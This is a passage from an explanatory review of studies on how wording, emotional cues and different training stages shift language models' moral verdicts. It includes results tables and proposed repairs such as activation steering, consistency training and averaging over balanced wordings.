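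Translating a case should preserve its facts, but communities that speak different languages may have different norms, and a model could reasonably adapt to them. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of their four collections contains the majority verdicts of people in each language. If the models were adapting to local norms, they should match each group about equally well. Instead, their score (from 0 to 1) was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

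The models' stated reasons varied less than their verdicts. In the model that Farid and colleagues examined most closely, reasoning about consequences was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty was. The low scores in Arabic and Hindi may reflect the models' weaker command of those languages. Whatever the cause, changing the language did not bring the verdicts closer to those of its speakers, which is evidence against seeing the variation as proper respect for local norms.

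### Stable for the right reasons

A good test of moral judgment therefore has to include changes that should alter the verdict as well as changes that should not. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) make a general argument for this in their *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Delphi's correct verdict on killing a bear to save a child could have been performance without competence. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision where the difference would matter.

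Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. In the tea case, one test might change the kind of tea or the narrator's closing sentence, and another might have him secretly pour the tea away or learn that his girlfriend's doctor had forbidden caffeine. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva mainly tested changes that should not affect the verdict, and none that clearly should reverse it.

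Existing tests also usually present cases in which someone has already picked out the morally important features. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Of these, 45 dealt with framing in some way and 28 measured consistency, but almost all used cases of this kind. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism, but the two papers share several authors, so it is not independent support.

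Forum posts contain more irrelevant detail than textbook dilemmas, which makes them a better test in this respect. But the narrator still chooses what to include, and a model that judges a single post doesn't have the other party's account. Only 3 of the 69 papers tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information.

No published study appears to reword real users' conversations about their own disputes and compare the verdicts. Klem and Peters came closer than most by using the public websites, but they submitted forum posts, each in a new conversation. People write forum posts for strangers to vote on and end them by asking for a verdict. Someone talking to a chat model may mention a quarrel in passing, add details after the first reply, or never ask who was at fault. Framing could then change which version of events the model accepts and what it advises, without producing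 a verdict to count in a flip rate.

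## Emotional cues

People who describe a dispute usually reveal how they feel about it, and the surrounding conversation may contain emotional cues unrelated to the dispute. Two experiments tested these cues separately. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, gave an emotion to the person who acted, so that one situation became "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, did not change the case but put an unrelated passage or image before it.

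Emotional cues shifted some models' answers in both experiments, but the two papers seem to disagree about whether people respond the same way. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' shifts, whereas Shaw and colleagues describe the models as mirroring trends in human psychology. Their evidence about people is very different. Saim and Jiang asked four annotators to judge cases in which the person acting felt an emotion, while Shaw and colleagues tested no people and relied on earlier research into smells, noise and other features of the surroundings.

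### Whose feeling it is

When adding emotion to a scenario changes a system's verdict, whether the change is a mistake depends on the kind of emotion added. The feelings of the person acting can be evidence about the act because they may reveal a motive or an attitude to the harm, but an incidental emotion can't be, because it is unrelated to the act.

| Added text | Who has the feeling | What it could properly change |
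|---|---|---|
| "Out of compassion, I ..." | The person acting | The motive, and so perhaps the verdict on the act |
| "Feeling remorse, I ..." | The person acting | How much blame the person deserves |
| A foul smell some time before the person chooses | The person acting | Almost nothing, though it may suggest a bad mood |
| A foul smell before the judge hears about someone else's act | The judge | Nothing |

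Saim and Jiang meant the emotional cues to be separate from the act and did not allow added explanations such as "because". But readers will naturally assume that a person who feels remorse regrets the act, and "out of anger" is an explicit motive. A judge who views an act more favorably because it was done out of compassion is not necessarily making a mistake.

Remorse is harder to assess. Regretting an injury afterwards can reduce the blame for it without making it acceptable. In many of the rewritten situations, though, the remorse comes during the act, and someone who goes ahead despite feeling that it is wrong may deserve more blame. A judge who gives a single rating of "moral acceptability" can mix these considerations.

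An unpleasant smell at a station cannot make it more acceptable to abandon an injured stranger later that day. Shaw and colleagues removed extreme passages, such as those about a death in the family, because these events might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They still warn that people can disagree about what is morally irrelevant. In their example of an unpleasant passage, a drunk man grabs "your" sleeve, which could be a reason to be wary of the next stranger.

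### Adding a feeling to the narrator

Saim and Jiang took 4,678 contested situations from Social Chemistry, the collection that supplied most of Delphi's training examples. GPT-5.1 chose one positive and one negative emotion to suit each situation, then added each emotion to a separate rewrite using one of four patterns: "Feeling [emotion]", "Out of [emotion]", "In my [emotion]" or an adverb such as "angrily". Seven models then rated the original and both rewrites from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

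The researchers repeated the test with 1,008 claims from ETHICS about what someone deserves. The claims come in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, the speaker expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary in one claim, and because she cheated on him in another. Every claim in a group received the same emotions.

The table shows the average change in rating for the divided situations and the distance between the two emotional versions. The last column gives the share of claim groups in which an emotion reversed the order of the reasonable and unreasonable claims.

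| Judge | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Distance between them | Reversals (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 | 11% / 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 4% / 3% |
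| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 | – |

The difference in ratings between the two emotional versions is the best measure of the emotion's effect, because both rewrites also add words and often turn a fragment ("buying a purebred puppy") into a first-person sentence. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B gave higher ratings under both kinds of emotion, which may be partly due to the rewriting itself.

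The size of the shifts is uncertain because the models saw all three versions together. The main text describes the ratings as independent, but the prompt in the appendix contains the original and both rewrites. Saim and Jiang tell the model to consider how much the emotions change the acceptability, and to compare each rewrite with the original in a sentence. These instructions imply that the emotion ought to matter, which could have enlarged the shifts. They could also have helped a more capable model notice the comparison and keep its ratings consistent. Sending each version to a fresh session would have avoided both problems.

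The reversal rate of up to 20% is a share of groups of claims, about 50 of the 252 groups for Llama-3.1-8B. Read literally, the formula also counts as reversals ties and groups that the model ordered wrongly at first and correctly afterwards. Saim and Jiang do not report a noise floor, so the rates of 3% and 4% could be mostly random variation. They also report that emotions narrowed the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims in 18% to 58% of groups, but a gap that varied at random would narrow about half the time.

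The shifts also occurred in situations on which most people agree. Llama-3.1-8B shifted slightly more in these situations (+1.18 and −0.87) than in divided ones, while Qwen-3-8B shifted less (+0.97 and −0.64). GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash again barely shifted.

### Remorse, relief and the four annotators

Some emotions went against the general pattern. Remorse, a negative emotion, usually raised ratings, and relief, a positive one, often lowered them. Excluding both changes Qwen-3-30B's average shift under negative emotion from +0.15 to −0.38, and GPT-5.1's from −0.24 to −0.47. The average for negative emotion therefore depends heavily on how often remorse is included.

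Saim and Jiang suggest that the models learned to treat remorse as an admission of wrongdoing that earns forgiveness, and relief as a sign that the narrator had expected trouble. The situation may matter as much as the emotion. In one rewrite, a parent feels relieved when cutting off a teenage daughter's internet access, which could suggest that the parent acted for convenience. GPT-5.1 also picked emotions to fit each situation, so the remorse and anger cases involve different acts. To compare the two emotions fairly, an experimenter would have to assign them at random.

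In the human study, four annotators each rated all three versions of 100 situations. The average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one annotator raised the ratings for positive emotions and lowered them for negative ones. The other three raised their ratings for negative emotions by averages of 0.08 to 0.85.

The study has many ratings, but they come from only four annotators, which limits how well the results generalise to other people. If the annotators are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference between a person's ratings of the two emotional versions runs from about −0.9 to +0.9 points. Only the two models with 8 billion parameters fall well outside this interval. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some small models react more strongly than people do, but it can't show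 that people are unaffected or that GPT-5.1 differs from people.

Like the models, all four annotators gave higher ratings when the narrator felt remorse. Anger lowered the models' ratings, but its effect on the annotators' averages ranged from −1.1 to +0.6 points. If the six negative emotions were equally common, each of these human averages comes from only about 17 situations.

### An unpleasant passage before the question

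Shaw and colleagues used ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant passages from a database of personal stories that readers had scored for pleasantness. In the sample pleasant passage, someone enjoys a quiet Saturday breakfast, and in the neutral one, someone untangles an elaborate hairdo after a party. The drunk man at the station is from the unpleasant one, which dwells on his smell. The word "Later" separates each passage from the moral question.

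Their main test used MoralChoice, a collection of short scenarios that each offer two actions. In the clear cases one action is obviously better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. In the dilemmas, both actions break some moral rule. Annotators had marked which of ten rules, such as "do not kill", each action breaks. For each rule, Shaw and colleagues kept the scenarios in which one action follows the rule and the other breaks it. They then calculated

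*p*(follows) / [*p*(follows) + *p*(breaks)],

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to choosing that action. They tried both orders of the options and averaged the results.

If a model gives a probability of 60% to helping, 20% to ignoring the victim and 20% to some other reply, the measure is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. It is also 75% if the probabilities are 3%, 1% and 96%. The measure therefore does not show whether a passage has stopped the model from answering the question properly.

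The table gives the average result for the clear cases, in per cent.

| Model | No passage | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant | Unpleasant minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 | −12.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 | −0.9 |

The shift of over 30% reported in the abstract is for Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Unpleasant passages lowered its score by 29.7 points, or 31% of its starting value. But passages of every kind affected this model's score, and neutral ones lowered it by 20.5 points, so the unpleasant content accounts for only about 9 points of the drop.

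The passages may simply have made Llama-3.2-3B's answers depend less on the question. In the dilemmas, a neutral passage lowered its score from 56.1% to 52.3%, and an unpleasant one lowered it to 51.2%. All its scores moved toward 50%, the score expected from random choice. A score that starts at 96% can fall much further toward 50% than one that starts at 56%.

Neutral passages are therefore the right comparison, since they also make the prompt longer. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tests emotional stories in decisions governed by rules, also keeps the neutral text within 10% of the emotional text's length. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered Qwen3-4B's score by nearly 13 points in the clear cases and GPT-4.1's by less than one. Unpleasant images changed the scores of the two small models that Shaw and colleagues tested with them by at most about 1.6 points.

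These differences are too consistent across scenarios to be chance, but other unpleasant passages might not have the same effect. The statistical tests account for variation between scenarios but not between passages, and there were only ten passages of each kind. Emotional openings seem to matter less on non-moral tasks. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional openings usually changed accuracy on standard tests only slightly, though the effect varied between tasks, models and emotions.

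The wording of the question may explain part of Qwen3-4B's fall. The passages describe what happened to "you", and the question is "Which of the following would you do?" When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, it sometimes discussed what a person was likely to do after such an experience, for example if they were in a bad mood. Predicting that an upset person will behave badly is different from judging that bad behaviour is acceptable. On a sample of 50 scenarios, reasoning reduced the difference between neutral and unpleasant passages from 11.3 points to 1.2.

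Shaw and colleagues also told the models to ignore morally irrelevant circumstances. They conclude that this did not help consistently. It had little effect on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but for Qwen3-4B it reduced the difference from 12.7 points to 2.8.

### Judging other people's acts

Two further tests avoid the problem of prediction because the passage describes something the judge experienced, while someone else performed the act being judged. In one, the models judged 500 everyday actions from Delphi's Norm Bank as good, acceptable or wrong. In the other, they judged 250 posts from the "Am I the Asshole" forum. The figures below are average probabilities in per cent. The last two columns combine the verdict that the narrator was at fault with the verdict that everyone was.

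| Model | Action "wrong", neutral passage | Action "wrong", unpleasant passage | Narrator blamed, neutral passage | Narrator blamed, unpleasant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 35.0 | 50.2 | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.9 | 33.1 | 25.7 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 39.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.5 | 32.8 | 8.6 | 9.3 |

On the short questions, unpleasant passages made the three small models harsher. The increases of 15 and 16 points for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B are the strongest evidence in the paper that an irrelevant feeling can shift a moral verdict. GPT-4.1 became slightly less harsh.

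On the forum posts, unpleasant text did not consistently make models more severe. Shaw and colleagues emphasise that every model blamed everyone more often after an unpleasant passage than after a neutral one. But Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B blamed the narrator alone much less often, so they blamed narrators less often overall. For Qwen3-4B, the presence of a passage mattered more than its tone. Without one, it blamed narrators 51.8% of the time, about twice as often as after a neutral passage.

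A further weakness of Llama-3.2-3B's results is that unpleasant passages made the model less likely to give a valid verdict. Its probabilities for the five permitted verdicts add up to about 72% without a passage and 62% after an unpleasant one.

### Copied from people or learned from words

Shaw and colleagues compare their results with experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Those experiments measured behavior rather than moral judgment. The closest human comparison to the Norm Bank test is the disgust experiments, which have not established that an unrelated feeling makes moral judgments harsher.

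Whether the small models exaggerated a real human tendency depends on how large the effect is in people. By the conversion used earlier for positive and negative wording, Landy and Goodwin's uncorrected average for disgust corresponds to a difference of about 4 percentage points, and their corrected average corresponds to no difference. The larger estimate by Salvo and colleagues corresponds to about 16 points, which would match Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. If Landy and Goodwin's estimate is more accurate, as seems more likely, the two models reacted to unpleasantness in a way that people mostly do not. Neither comparison is exact, because the passages evoke more than disgust and no people read them before judging the same cases.

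A model could learn such a reaction from language alone. Writers often describe wrongdoing in terms of filth and stench, as in "a dirty trick", so unpleasant words and condemnation occur together even if smelling something foul doesn't make anyone a harsher judge. In Shaw and colleagues' tests, all three base models scored 1.4 to 4.2 points lower after unpleasant passages than after neutral ones, which is consistent with this explanation. But the base models scored only 65% to 72% without a passage, so these small falls are hard to compare with those of the fine-tuned versions.

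Models may also have learned what people believe about emotions. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in language models either by describing a feeling in the prompt and having the model adopt it, or by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with the emotion, without changing the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, disgust raised condemnation ratings under both methods. Anger led the model to recommend harsher punishment.

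When the emotion came from the prompt, the model reasoned calmly about what someone with that feeling ought to choose. When told to feel fear, for example, it refused nearly every gamble, however favourable. Inducing emotion by altering the model's internal activity produced smaller shifts in its choices, which still depended on the payoff, as people's do. Tak and colleagues suggest that prompting leads a model to apply a popular theory of how emotions work, which would explain its extreme reactions.

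This explanation fits disgust especially well. A model could have learned the early claim that disgust makes people harsher even if the people who wrote its training text had no such tendency. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) makes a related argument about decision-making in general, proposing that models can become extremely sensitive to documented human behaviour instead of just copying people's preferences. But disgust also raised condemnation when Tak and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, using a prompt that gave it no feeling to reason about. The association between disgust and wrongdoing may therefore be part of how the model represents the two ideas.

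Qwen3-4B did not reproduce every reported human effect. In earlier experiments, angry people gave less to welfare recipients and sad people gave more. Prompting the model with these emotions caused no consistent change, and altering its internal activity raised the amounts for both emotions.

Remorse is the best candidate for a cue whose effect models inherited from people, because it shifted the judgments of people and most models in the same direction. It is also the most plausibly morally relevant cue, so the models may have learned a reasonable rule about blame and applied it too broadly to whether acts are acceptable. For unpleasantness unrelated to the act, the evidence favours the explanation that models learned a verbal association that people seldom act on.

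### Frontier models from 2026

GPT-4.1 was already an old model when Shaw and colleagues' paper appeared. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) used the same passages with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. They placed a randomly chosen passage before each of 1,000 short cases and asked the model to list the morally relevant features. In one case, a woman must decide whether to skip a family ritual that pressures the same women into unpaid care work.

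Kilov and colleagues converted each list into a vector, a long string of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how closely the vectors for the two versions of a case aligned. A score of 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Each model's average score was between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the models' lists still reflected the case when the passages were added. The passages did, however, change the number of features that most models listed.

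However, comparing answers across unrelated cases is a weak test. Measuring random variation would require comparing two sets of answers to the same unaltered case. If these also matched at about 0.86, the passages had almost no effect, but if they matched at 0.97, the passages changed the lists considerably. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes. They also ran every model at a high reasoning setting, which may have made the models more stable, as reasoning did for Qwen3-4B.

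A list of features also doesn't show how much weight each one carries. In Shaw and colleagues' forum test, the passages changed verdicts without noticeably changing the moral values the models cited in their reasons. The newer models' verdicts may therefore change even when their lists of features stay the same.

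## What training adds and what it can remove

The experiments so far tested finished models, which makes it hard to tell which part of the training caused a sensitivity to framing. To find out, researchers need models that share one part of their training and differ in another.

### One base model, trained in two ways

In their fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three related models: the base version of Llama 3.1, its chat version, and Centaur, the version fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments. As Dolan reports, only the chat version showed a strong preference for inaction and a strong tendency to answer "no".

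This result counts against the idea that chatbots inherit the two biases directly from human writing, because the base model learned from little else and doesn't show them. Centaur was further trained on people's answers to psychologists' questions and doesn't show them either, so those answers are probably not the source. Its result also shows that not all further training produces the biases. The likely source is the particular training that turns a base model into a chatbot, though Cheung and colleagues call their result only "some evidence" for this.

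Their caution is justified, partly because base models are poorly suited to questionnaires. A base model continues text, and its continuation of a dilemma may depend only loosely on the dilemma's content. Suppose a model would show a 20-point gap between its "no" and "yes" answers, but half of its answers are effectively random. The measured gap would be only 10 points. A weak result from a base model can therefore mean either that it has no bias or that random answers are partly hiding one.

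Chat training also combines example answers with people's preferences, and both include some data about safety. In its headline, 404 Media puts the blame on training for "good" behaviour, but comparing the model before and after all of chat training can't show which stage was responsible.

Finally, all three models belong to one family. In Lee and colleagues' paired dilemmas, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action in both versions far more often than inaction, so chat training does not always push a model toward inaction.

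### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. Itzhak and some of the same colleagues had reported in 2024 that models trained to follow instructions showed stronger cognitive biases than their base versions, the models that pretraining produces. This suggested that the instruction training was the cause. The 2025 experiment tested this by swapping the training data of two models.

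The two base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo-7B's developers had fine-tuned it on a collection of instructions and answers called Tulu-2, and T5-11B's developers had used a different collection, Flan. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned both models on both collections. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random starting conditions, because chance alone can make two training runs differ. They measured 32 biases in the 12 models, including the framing effect and a preference for the status quo. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one that contains a biasing element, and gives a score between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the model's answers shifted in the direction seen in people.

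Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same collection of instructions, which suggests that the biases come from pretraining rather than from the instructions. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

The resemblance was weak, though. A silhouette score measures how cleanly items fall into groups, with 1 for perfect separation and 0 for overlapping groups. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instructions and 0.014 for random groups. This means the bias profiles of two models were on average about 11% closer together if they shared a base model than if they didn't, and about 4% closer if they shared instructions. Most of the variation between models was related to neither the base model nor the instructions.

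The original versions of the two models show how this fits with the Llama 3.1 result. In the table, the certainty effect is an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes, and belief bias is judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
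| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models scored close to zero on all three biases, and large scores appeared only after fine-tuning. Similarly, only the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed strong biases. But in the first two rows, fine-tuning pushed the two models in opposite directions. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' fine-tuning instructions, most versions of OLMo still scored negative on these two biases and most versions of T5 still scored positive. They therefore suppose that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out.

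Cheung and colleagues compared chat training with no chat training, whereas Itzhak and colleagues compared one set of instructions with another. The second design could not detect an influence common to all chat training. If Tulu-2 and Flan both taught a model to say "no", for example, all 12 models would have learned to do so, and swapping the sets would not have revealed it.

The exchange has other limits as evidence about moral framing. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their pretraining text. The main experiment fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, which could have limited how far the instructions changed the models, though the Llama 2 and Mistral versions were fully fine-tuned. The experiments measured general biases rather than responses to moral dilemmas. The two collections contain example answers, so the main experiment did not test training on people's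 preferences, the stage most likely to reward a cautious "no".

### What preference scores reward

Developers seldom have people rate every answer during preference training. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. If two answers have the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

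1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

The chat model then learns to give answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, this training changes the odds between two answers in a simple way:

odds after training = odds before training × e^((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty.

Under this formula, a slight human preference can become a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer a cautious "no" to an equally good "yes" 55% of the time, which gives a score difference of 0.20. With β at 0.1, a model that began with an even split ends up answering "no" 88% of the time, and one that began at 60% ends up at 92%. Pretraining sets the starting odds, and preference training multiplies them. This mechanism doesn't require a strong bias in either the base model or the raters, but no published experiment has shown that it is how Llama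 3.1 came to favour "no".

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined the scores directly. They had ten publicly available reward models score every item in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contained between about 128,000 and 256,000 items, including fragments of words and code. One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The researchers repeated the test with the "best" and the "worst" thing ever.

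For the "best" question, scores in nine of the ten models rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. For example, a change from "nice" to "wonderful" raised the score more than a change from "awful" to "unpleasant". For the "worst" question, the models were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, but only five of the ten clearly showed this. Christian and colleagues compare the pattern to an experiment in which people choose between a fairly ordinary holiday and one with many attractions and many drawbacks. People tend to pick the second holiday both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel.

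The comparison with people is loose. The two questions about holidays concern one decision, so the answers contradict each other. The best thing ever and the worst thing ever are different things, so a good scorer should change its scores when the question changes. The models' failure to treat "worst" as the reverse of "best" could count as a fault. Non-committal answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions, and many items scored badly on both. Some of this is also reasonable, since a scrap of computer code is a bad answer to either question. A closer test would give a reward model the same two options twice, once with a question about which to choose and once with a question about which to reject.

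The result still matters for chat training because developers ask raters which of two answers is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models less able to tell a bad answer from a very bad one, which is where precision matters most for safety.

The reward models also showed traces of pretraining. Eight of the ten gave higher scores to more common words as answers to the "worst" question, after adjusting for how positive each word was. Raters have no obvious reason to prefer common words, so this preference probably came from the reward models' own base models. If so, pretraining can influence a chat model twice, through its own base model and through the reward model that scores its answers.

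### Removing a frame from inside the model

If both stages of training contribute to a sensitivity, changing the fine-tuning data may not remove it. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress it while the model is answering, without retraining. They collected 24,070 two-option cases, including moral dilemmas, medical triage decisions, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal roles. They used a language model to rewrite the cases in three ways. The first described the situation in terms that favour certain values, so that "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". The second described an option's results as coming soon or much later. The third made an option more vivid.

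Hwang and colleagues always used frames that favored the option the model had not chosen, so their flip rates measure how easily a frame can change a model's first answer. Randomly assigned frames would probably flip fewer verdicts. As a baseline, they also paraphrased the cases without adding a frame. The table gives the percentage of moral-dilemma verdicts that flipped, with the rate for plain paraphrases in brackets.

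| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 38.0 (14.3) | 33.4 (12.4) | 42.6 (13.1) |
| Timing | 11.5 (15.5) | 9.9 (13.2) | 26.1 (13.3) |
| Vividness | 12.9 (12.7) | 9.6 (8.8) | 12.5 (9.2) |

On moral dilemmas, only the frames about values flipped clearly more verdicts than paraphrasing in all three models. Those frames are hard to defend as neutral. Calling a post a contested idea drops the claim that it is harmful, and a judge who notices this has a reason to decide differently. Frames about timing have the same problem in medicine, where they had their largest effects. They flipped 78.8% of Llama's triage verdicts, but a patient who will benefit right now may well deserve to go first.

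The repair, called VALIGN, has three parts. The first is an instruction to step back from the urgency, vividness and emotional pull of the presentation and be guided by core values. For the second, Hwang and colleagues asked the model which values it bases decisions on and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers, at a point about two thirds of the way through its layers. They added this pattern to the model's activity whenever it judged a case. For the third, they compared the model's activity on framed and unframed cases and found the four directions in which timing and vividness changed it most. They then removed whatever part of the activity lay along those directions. If *h* is the original activity, *w* the pattern for values, α its strength and *v*₁ to *v*₄ the four directions, the result is

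*h*′ = *h* + α*w* − Σ [(*h* + α*w*) · *v*ᵢ] *v*ᵢ.

The next table gives the average flip rate across all the frames and kinds of case, in per cent.

| Model | No repair | Instruction only | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 | 20.8 | 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3 | 22.0 | 21.1 |

All three models became more consistent. For Qwen, the written instruction produced nearly all of the improvement, and altering the model's internal activity added less than one point. For Llama, the instruction produced about half of the improvement. Mistral improved little, and frames about values still flipped 31.5% of its verdicts.

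Asking the models to evaluate the case objectively raised the overall flip rate to between 50.7% and 53.1%, and asking them to give reasons first also raised it. With two options, random answers would flip half the time, so these prompts may have disrupted the models' answers in general rather than making them more sensitive to frames.

Hwang and colleagues tested VALIGN on combinations of their frames, where it again cut Llama's flip rate by more than a third, and on triage cases with three options. They did not test it on any kind of frame it was not built for, but their experiments with parts of the repair suggest that it would not transfer well. Removing the four directions made almost no difference to Llama's flips under frames about values, which they had not used to find those directions. Without this step, the other two parts made the model steadier against one kind of frame but raised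 its flip rate under timing frames from 30.2% to 45.6%.

They also checked whether the repaired models still answered correctly in the two kinds of case with an accepted answer. In triage, accuracy under a frame rose slightly or stayed level for every model, but it reached only 46% to 54%. That is close to chance, so it had little room to fall. In the role conflicts, accuracy rose by up to 16.5 points for Qwen but fell by up to 14.3 for Llama and 18.8 for Mistral, which ended at 42.1% under frames about values, below the 50% expected from guessing. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the added values may conflict with the obligations that decide these cases.

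None of this directly tests whether VALIGN makes a model less responsive to changes that matter. That would require pairs in which a changed fact should change the verdict. The risk is greatest for timing, because the directions that carry a misleading impression of urgency may also carry real urgency. A repaired model could have a low flip rate and still judge poorly, for example by treating "she will die tonight" like "she may die in ten years."

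### Training for the same answer

Developers can also train for consistency directly by penalizing the model when it gives different verdicts on two wordings of the same case. In the earlier invented example, a penalty strong enough to force the same answer for both wordings has the same result as pooling the labels, and the model classifies the act as wrong 57.5% of the time. Consistency training therefore moves the model to the average of the two verdicts, which is a sensible compromise only if neither wording is more misleading than the other.

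Without any labels, a model could avoid the penalty by answering "wrong" to everything. To prevent this, the training needs a second kind of pair, in which a small edit changes the facts and should change the verdict. Delphi's training included something close to both kinds of pair, which may help explain why it handled direct negations well.

The clearest test of whether training against one kind of influence also reduces the effect of others comes from outside ethics. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer questions the same way with a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a user's remark that a certain answer seems right, as it had without the cue. Training against one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning from that cue by 86% on tasks not included in the training. For other kinds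 of cue, the average reduction was 37%.

Moral wording is harder to treat this way because the method needs a clean prompt to copy from. A developer can delete a user's opinion from a chemistry question, but Carl's case has to state an outcome, and neither "saved" nor "killed" is free of framing. The reductions also measure only how often the model followed a misleading cue, so they would be just as large if the model had also learned to ignore useful remarks from the user.

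Training can reduce one framing effect while making another worse. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the model trained on its own moral arguments became less sensitive to the order of the options but accepted users' framing slightly more often. A developer who measured only sensitivity to order would have concluded that the training worked.

### Averaging over balanced wordings

A simpler repair is to leave the model unchanged, ask it the same question in several equivalent forms, and average its verdicts. The developer chooses the forms so that the unwanted tendencies cancel out.

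Let *s* be the probability that a model would favour helping the roommate if wording had no influence, and let *b* be the amount that a habit of answering "no" adds to the probability of that answer. When asked whether to help, the model favours helping with probability *s* − *b*. When asked whether to refuse help, it favours helping with probability *s* + *b*, because "no" now means helping. The average of the two probabilities is *s*, so averaging removes the effect of the habit even when *b* is unknown.

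The bias cancels exactly only if *s* − *b* and *s* + *b* both stay between 0 and 100%. If *s* is 95% and *b* is 20 points, the two answers favour helping 75% and 100% of the time, so the average is 87.5% rather than 95%. This limit matters in practice because chat models often give the same answer nearly every time. If a model answers "no" to everything, the average is 50% for every case. That is the correct result, since its answers contain no information about the case, but either question alone would have suggested a firm view.

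Averaging should cover only different wordings of the same situation. Averaging over the versions before and during the call would erase a difference that some people consider morally important.

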